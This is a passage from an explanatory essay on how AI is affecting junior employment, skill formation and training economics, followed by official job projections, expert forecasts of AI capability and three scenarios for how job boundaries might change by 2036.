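A 9% fall in the number of juniors can result from a much larger fall in hiring. Suppose a firm has 100 juniors who each stay in the role for four years, so it normally hires 25 a year. If it hires 19 a year instead, a cut of 24%, it will have 91 juniors after six quarters. The cut in hiring matters more for the future supply of specialists, because it determines how many people begin to learn the work.

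Hosseini and Lichtinger also looked at the tasks listed in a sample of job ads. After 2023, AI-adopting firms' ads for junior jobs became less likely to list tasks that AI can do, while their ads for senior jobs showed no similar change. But tasks that had belonged to senior jobs did not measurably move into junior ones. This is hard to reconcile with the hopeful view, which Grainger reports, that AI frees junior staff to take responsibility for finished work much earlier. The ads might not fully reflect such a change, since reviewing an agent's output was not a senior task before agents existed.

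Payroll records show a similar pattern more recently. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month through ADP, a company that runs payrolls. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. If it had kept pace, it would have been

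1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

above its actual level as a share of that higher figure, which is to say that young people's employment in exposed jobs is now 19% short. In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in even the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%, so AI has not caused mass job losses at these firms.

### How much of the fall AI explains

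Young people could be struggling for other reasons. There were only about 6% more job ads on Indeed at the end of 2025 than before the pandemic, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, and slow hiring hurts people without a job first. Interest rates rose in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back.

The timing of the fall that Hosseini and Lichtinger found is also hard to explain, because it began in the first quarter of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. They suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon. If those firms expected too much of AI, some of the junior jobs could return.

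Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured AI's effect. Some of the differences between more and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and it shrinks when the researchers allow for the education each occupation requires. That last result is ambiguous, because AI may affect educated workers most by supplying what they learned in college.

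Other results are harder to explain without AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computing jobs. Employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help them do the task. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that juniors at firms that adopted AI were more sensitive to changes in interest rates.

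Job ads from Texas support the same conclusion. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Dodini and Smith compared occupations within the same industry. By early 2025, ads had fallen by about 8% more for every additional 10 percentage points of an occupation's tasks that AI could automate. They estimate that AI reduced online job ads in Texas by 2.6% that year. Fewer than half of typical ads ask for more than two years' experience, so the loss probably falls mostly on newcomers.

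Svenja Gudell, Indeed's chief economist, argues that demand is growing most in the sectors most exposed to AI. Fortune (2026) reports that ads for software developers rose by 14% in the year to April 2026, and that more than 47% of them mentioned AI. Demand can grow in these sectors while beginners do worse. LinkUp sells data on job ads, and its *Inside the AI Revolution* finds that total hiring has been steady since 2022 but entry-level ads have fallen by 70%. It describes the growing AI roles as senior jobs. The 70% fall is far larger than those in the academic studies and probably depends on how LinkUp defines entry-level.

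AI therefore probably explains part of the fall in junior employment, though nobody has shown how much. In the past, people in new kinds of work tended to be younger than other workers, according to the later study by Autor and colleagues, but forward-deployed engineering and similar roles now mostly go to people who already have experience.

### Learning a programming library with AI

The juniors companies do hire may also learn less from their work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write both programs correctly if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

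The programmers who had used AI scored 17% lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who worked without AI did better than about 77% of those who had it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. This is worrying because supervisors of agents have to find errors.

The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions, up to 11 minutes in total. How much they learned varied greatly with how they used the assistant:

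| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
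| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with, so the table can't prove that a junior would learn more by copying their approach.

The experiment is also weak evidence about careers. It lasted about an hour, the quiz came straight afterwards, and more than half of the participants had at least seven years' experience, so they were learning a new tool rather than a profession. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because people can hand over a whole task without thinking of a question. The lost learning might not matter to a company whose agents handle Trio reliably, but it would matter if the agents made mistakes that only someone who knew the library could spot.

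### Whether generalists must first be specialists

A lawyer who now uses agents for tax and export questions may have spent ten years on contracts first. People may do broad work well with agents only because they once learned one field in depth. If that is right, the move towards generalists would depend on former specialists whom companies are no longer replacing.

Employers have begun to worry about this. Josh Bersin told Grainger that AI lets junior employees produce sophisticated analysis without the experience to evaluate it. Aaron Olman, a consultant, added that juniors still need to learn the manual processes behind automated systems before they take charge of them. At Goldman Sachs, the partner Chris Churchman fears that bankers who rely on AI's output will gradually lose their analytical skills, according to eFinancialCareers. (Losing a skill is a different problem from never acquiring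 it, and the colonoscopy studies disagree about whether experienced doctors lose theirs.)

The experiment at IG Group gives the argument some support, since marketing specialists could write a good article with AI and technologists could not. But the success of today's experienced generalists doesn't show that they needed their specialist years. Everyone with ten years' experience in 2026 began work before agents existed, so we can't compare them with people who learned any other way. Some of what they learned, such as how to lay out a spreadsheet, probably helps little in judging anyone's work.

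*Training for Obsolescence* (2025) describes a related problem. Its model assumes that basic knowledge of a field stays valuable, because people need it to use AI, and that advanced expertise does too, but that skill between these levels earns little because AI replaces it. If this assumption holds, people will have to spend several years being less valuable than the software before their expertise exceeds what it can do.

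AI can teach, but the trials so far suggest that this depends on whether the learner does the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews an experiment with about a thousand high-school students, in which an ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. In another trial, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while AI assessed and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures, a large gain. These learners did the task themselves and the AI commented, roughly as a good senior colleague does with a junior.

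Organisations could also train people through simulation. A law firm, for example, has thousands of finished contracts and knows which clauses later caused trouble. It could have trainees review the old drafts without AI, then show them what they missed. An AI agent could also invent cases of a kind that a trainee would otherwise see once in five years. Trainees might learn faster this way than from traditional junior work, much of which was repetitive. Simulation is less suited to teaching them to recognise when a client is hiding something or to judge what a colleague will agree to. No trial has yet followed people trained this way into senior jobs.

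Someone also has to pay for training. Junior work used to cover much of the cost because it was useful to clients or employers. Suppose a trainee costs $80,000 a year for two years and does work worth $70,000 a year, so the firm loses $20,000 in total. If it later earns $30,000 a year more from the trained specialist than it pays them, it recovers the loss in eight months. If agents reduce the value of the trainee's work to $20,000 a year, the firm loses $120,000 and needs four years to recover it. A rival could wait and hire the specialist in the third year, before the firm has recovered its loss.

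Paid apprenticeships are one way to solve this problem, if trainees accept lower pay or agree to stay for some years, or if the state or the whole industry shares the cost. Medicine already has part of the solution, because certification requires years of supervised practice whether or not a hospital needs the trainee's help. Marketing and software have no such rule, so each company can leave the training to others. The supply of specialists is therefore more at risk in loosely organised occupations, which are also the ones where AI most easily lets people do each other's work.

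## Forecasts for the next ten years

The right number of lawyers or radiologists to train today depends on how much work they will have in ten years and what kind of work it will be. Government statisticians, employers and AI experts have made relevant forecasts. Most predict how many people will hold a job or what AI will be able to do, but very few predict which tasks each job will include.

### Official job projections

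The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) cover 2025 to 2035. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports the figures for typists and data entry keyers.

| Occupation or group | Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 |
|---|---|
| Nurse practitioners | +41.0% |
| Data scientists | +34.6% |
| All occupations | +3.5% |
| Sales | −1.4% |
| Office and administrative support | −4.0% |
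| Data entry keyers | −26% |
| Word processors and typists | −34% |

The bureau's statisticians extend past trends and adjust them only where they see convincing evidence of a lasting change. They assume that technology will advance at its historical pace, partly because they have no data on how much more AI would raise productivity in one industry than in another. They also assume full employment in 2035. If AI made every industry more productive by the same percentage, the projected number of jobs would not change.

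The Bureau of Labor Statistics projections therefore can't show mass unemployment, and the modest changes in the table are partly an assumption rather than a finding. The bureau warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than it used to. The figure for office and administrative support was −3.9% in the projections for 2024 to 2034, barely changed after a year of rapid progress in AI.

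Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. The bureau expects the occupation to grow faster than any other because of its central role in team-based care. Nurse practitioners do some work that doctors used to do, so this growth implies that the boundary between medicine and nursing will keep moving. But the projection doesn't show which tasks will move, and the bureau doesn't attribute the growth to AI.

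The bureau also sorts occupations into four groups by how much of their work AI could do or already does. It warns that these *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* don't forecast employment, pay or adoption. Three of the five data sources assume AI no better than that of mid-2023, and all five treat an occupation's tasks as independent, unlike the models of strong and weak bundles. The categories and the projections also use a list of occupations from 2018, which would still have one line each for lawyers and accountants if they took over half of each other's work.

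Early results are mixed. The bureau had identified 18 occupations as exposed to AI, which together account for about 10 million jobs. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). But slides from the Chicago Fed show that the occupations where AI was most applicable grew overall between 2019 and 2024.

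### What employers expect

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 1,500 employers in 55 economies. They expect five broad trends, including technology and ageing populations, to create about 217 million jobs by 2032 and displace 128 million. They expect AI to be the largest single cause of both gains and losses, but to add only 0.4 million jobs on net.

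These employers have about 16,000 workers each on average, so we can learn little from the survey about new, small companies. Their expectations can also conflict with recent hiring. For example, they list software testers among the fastest-declining jobs, although software testing's share of ads on Upwork has been rising. Perhaps employers expect agents to do the testing soon, or the managers who answer surveys don't know much about testing.

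In the survey, more than half of the growing roles combine three or more broad groups of skills, compared with 14% of the declining ones. This comes close to a forecast about the breadth of jobs. If it is right, the average job will become broader, but no individual job has to change. For example, if a company goes from 50 broad jobs and 50 narrow ones to 60 and 40, its average job becomes broader even if everyone who stays does the same work as before. A role can also need several kinds of skill and still belong to one function, as nursing does.

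### When AI might match professionals

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). In April and May 2026, it asked them when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree this has happened before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

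Experts put a 25% chance on AI outperforming the best professionals in every occupation by 2039, assuming that it does so this century. They put an 80% chance on that assumption. If the median answers are treated as one person's view, the overall chance is therefore 20% by 2039 and a little lower by 2036. One occupation in which AI lags is enough to delay the date, so AI could change the work of lawyers and accountants long before it meets this standard.

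The experts also disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the panel's earlier answers and attributed about half of the variation to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff expect much faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, think AI could handle at least four fifths of their current work by 2030. The survey covered 10,980 American adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). On average, staff expected AI to do 75% of their own working hours by 2030, and employed adults expected 28%.

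Anthropic's staff have seen more of the technology than the public has, but they chose to work for a company whose success depends on it. The two groups were also answering about different jobs. Many of the staff write software, which agents do well, while the public includes carers and drivers, so some of the gap between their answers would remain even if everyone agreed about AI.

Both surveys forecast what AI will be able to do. Hinton's prediction about radiologists showed that this can differ greatly from what happens to a job.

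### The few forecasts about boundaries

Even detailed economic scenarios mostly do not model changes in the boundaries between jobs. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models growth, wages, unemployment and movement between occupations up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. An online version of the model, Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, divides a nurse's tasks into those that AI leaves unchanged, helps with, automates or creates. It does not cover whether the nurse also takes over some of a doctor's tasks.

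Some forecasts address the boundaries between jobs, but loosely. Work that AI creates, such as supervising its output, may spread through existing occupations instead of always producing new job titles, according to Allwork.Space's *AI Is Creating New Work Architect and AI Steward Roles* (2026), which reports on World Economic Forum research. This fits the evidence on new roles so far. Industry analyst Dion Hinchcliffe goes further. In Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026), he writes that AI is "dismantling the old division of labor" and that workers will direct swarms of agents. He also cites the Copilot experiment at 66 firms, which detected no wider reallocation of tasks. His claim could still be right about agents, but it can't be tested without a date and a measure.

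Forecasting groups could now ask their panels, for example, whether the overlap between the tasks in job ads for lawyers and for sales staff will double by 2031. The answers could be scored because researchers already extract task lists from ads.

### Why change could be fast

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the software tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey began, the best model completed 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

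The experts' median forecast for when agents would complete eight-hour tasks was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Task length would need to double only once every three years to go from 3.1 hours to eight by the middle of 2030. Agents already often finish software tasks that take a person a day or more, so 2030 looks late, although they may still succeed less than 80% of the time.

Small differences in this rate have large effects over ten years. If the length doubles every three years, it will reach about 31 hours by 2036, or four working days. If it doubles every year, it will reach about 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work. An agent could draft a contract and negotiate it for a few days in the first case, and run a large project that now passes through several departments in the second. But 80% reliability is low for such work. If a project has five of these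 tasks in a row and nobody corrects the failures, all five will succeed only about a third of the time.

Forecasters also revise their dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his expected date for human-level AI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Anyone planning a ten-year training programme should probably put little weight on forecasts from a single year.

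New companies could speed up the change, because they have no departments to merge. A founder who starts with agents can hire one lawyer to check contracts and never build a legal team. If companies like this employ 1% of an industry's workers in 2026 and their share doubles every two years, it will reach 32% by 2036. If it doubles every four years, it will be under 6%. There are no good figures yet for their actual share or its growth.

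### Why change could be slow

Long training is enough by itself to slow change in the licensed professions. An American cardiologist needs about ten years, counting medical school, so nearly everyone who will qualify by 2036 has already started. Laws and insurance rules can change sooner, but even a small exemption can cause a lot of argument, as Utah's prescription pilot programmes did.

Companies also take time to reorganise around a new technology. The classic example is electricity, which *The Dynamo and the Computer* (Paul David, 1990) compares with computers. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s.

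In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The shafts still determined where the machines stood, so work moved through the building much as before. Later, owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. This often required a new building, so growing industries, which were putting up new factories anyway, had the advantage.

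Many companies seem to be still at the stage of giving each department its own agent while leaving approvals and hand-offs in place. In the World Economic Forum's *Beyond the AI pilot* (2026), Muhammad Sohail writes that AI use has surged while firm-wide productivity has stayed largely flat. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and often said that the most valuable uses of AI involved reorganising roles.

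The delay should be shorter for agents than it was for electric motors, because reorganising an office doesn't require a new building and agents can help plan the change. But if the delay is a third as long as the 40 years from Edison's power station to the 1920s, counted from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the main reorganisation would not come until around 2036. The count could arguably start later, since the agents that could replace whole hand-offs are more recent than ChatGPT.

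### Three paths to 2036

The three paths below are inferences from the evidence on firms, medicine and agents, not published forecasts. Each depends on how well agents coordinate and how much checking their work needs.

On the first path, agents keep getting better at single tasks but stay unreliable at coordinating with people and one another. Companies use them inside departments, while people still move work between departments, such as from sales to legal to tax. Functions persist, but neighbouring specialties within them blur, as web analysis and marketing did at IG Group. Licensed specialists keep their cases and use AI for notes and second opinions. In the scenarios of Imas, Koh and Legg, agents reach a point at which human coordinators lose their jobs. On this path they never reach it, so project managers remain necessary. Engineers who fit agents to each client's systems also stay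 busy. An early sign of this path would be that job ads for coordination recover relative to other ads, even as agents pass harder tests on individual tasks.

On the second path, agents coordinate well but still make mistakes that only an expert would notice. One agent can handle a contract from quote to signature. Sales, pricing and contract administration merge into one job, organised by customer, while legal and finance remain mainly to check the work. A lawyer who used to spend four hours on a contract and now spends one hour checking it can handle at most four times as many.

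On this path, the right to sign off on work becomes scarce, which strengthens the licensed specialties. Some might divide further, because cheaper contracts or scans bring in enough extra work to keep a narrower expert busy. Most new work is added to existing jobs, though large organisations also employ specialists to audit agents and set their permissions. Training is the weak point, because companies need experts to check work but are hiring fewer of the juniors who could become those experts. Early signs of this path would be unfinished work piling up at review, as may already be happening in software, and pay rising faster for people who can sign off on work than for colleagues who can't.

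On the third path, people only need to spot-check agents' work. If the lawyer has to check only one contract in twenty, the same hour covers twenty contracts instead of one. Most functions then shrink to a few people who set budgets, make decisions and take responsibility, and a small company might have no separate departments. Separation of duties remains, but independent agents do much of the checking.

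On this path, the future of licensed specialties depends mainly on law. Surgeons still have to operate. Specialists who mostly read images or give advice could lose their routine cases within a few years of a rule change, and they might still be certified after most of their work is gone. New roles include testing agents before use and investigating their failures, but these employ far fewer people than the work the agents took over. The clearest early sign would be an insurer that charges less to cover losses from unchecked professional work than a human check costs. Another would be good results from Utah after doctors stop reviewing each prescription.

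Different fields could be on different paths. Automated tests can check much of what a coding agent writes, so software may reach the third path while export law is still on the second. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives less than a 20% chance that AI will beat top professionals in every office occupation by 2036, but a single field could reach the third path even if that doesn't happen.
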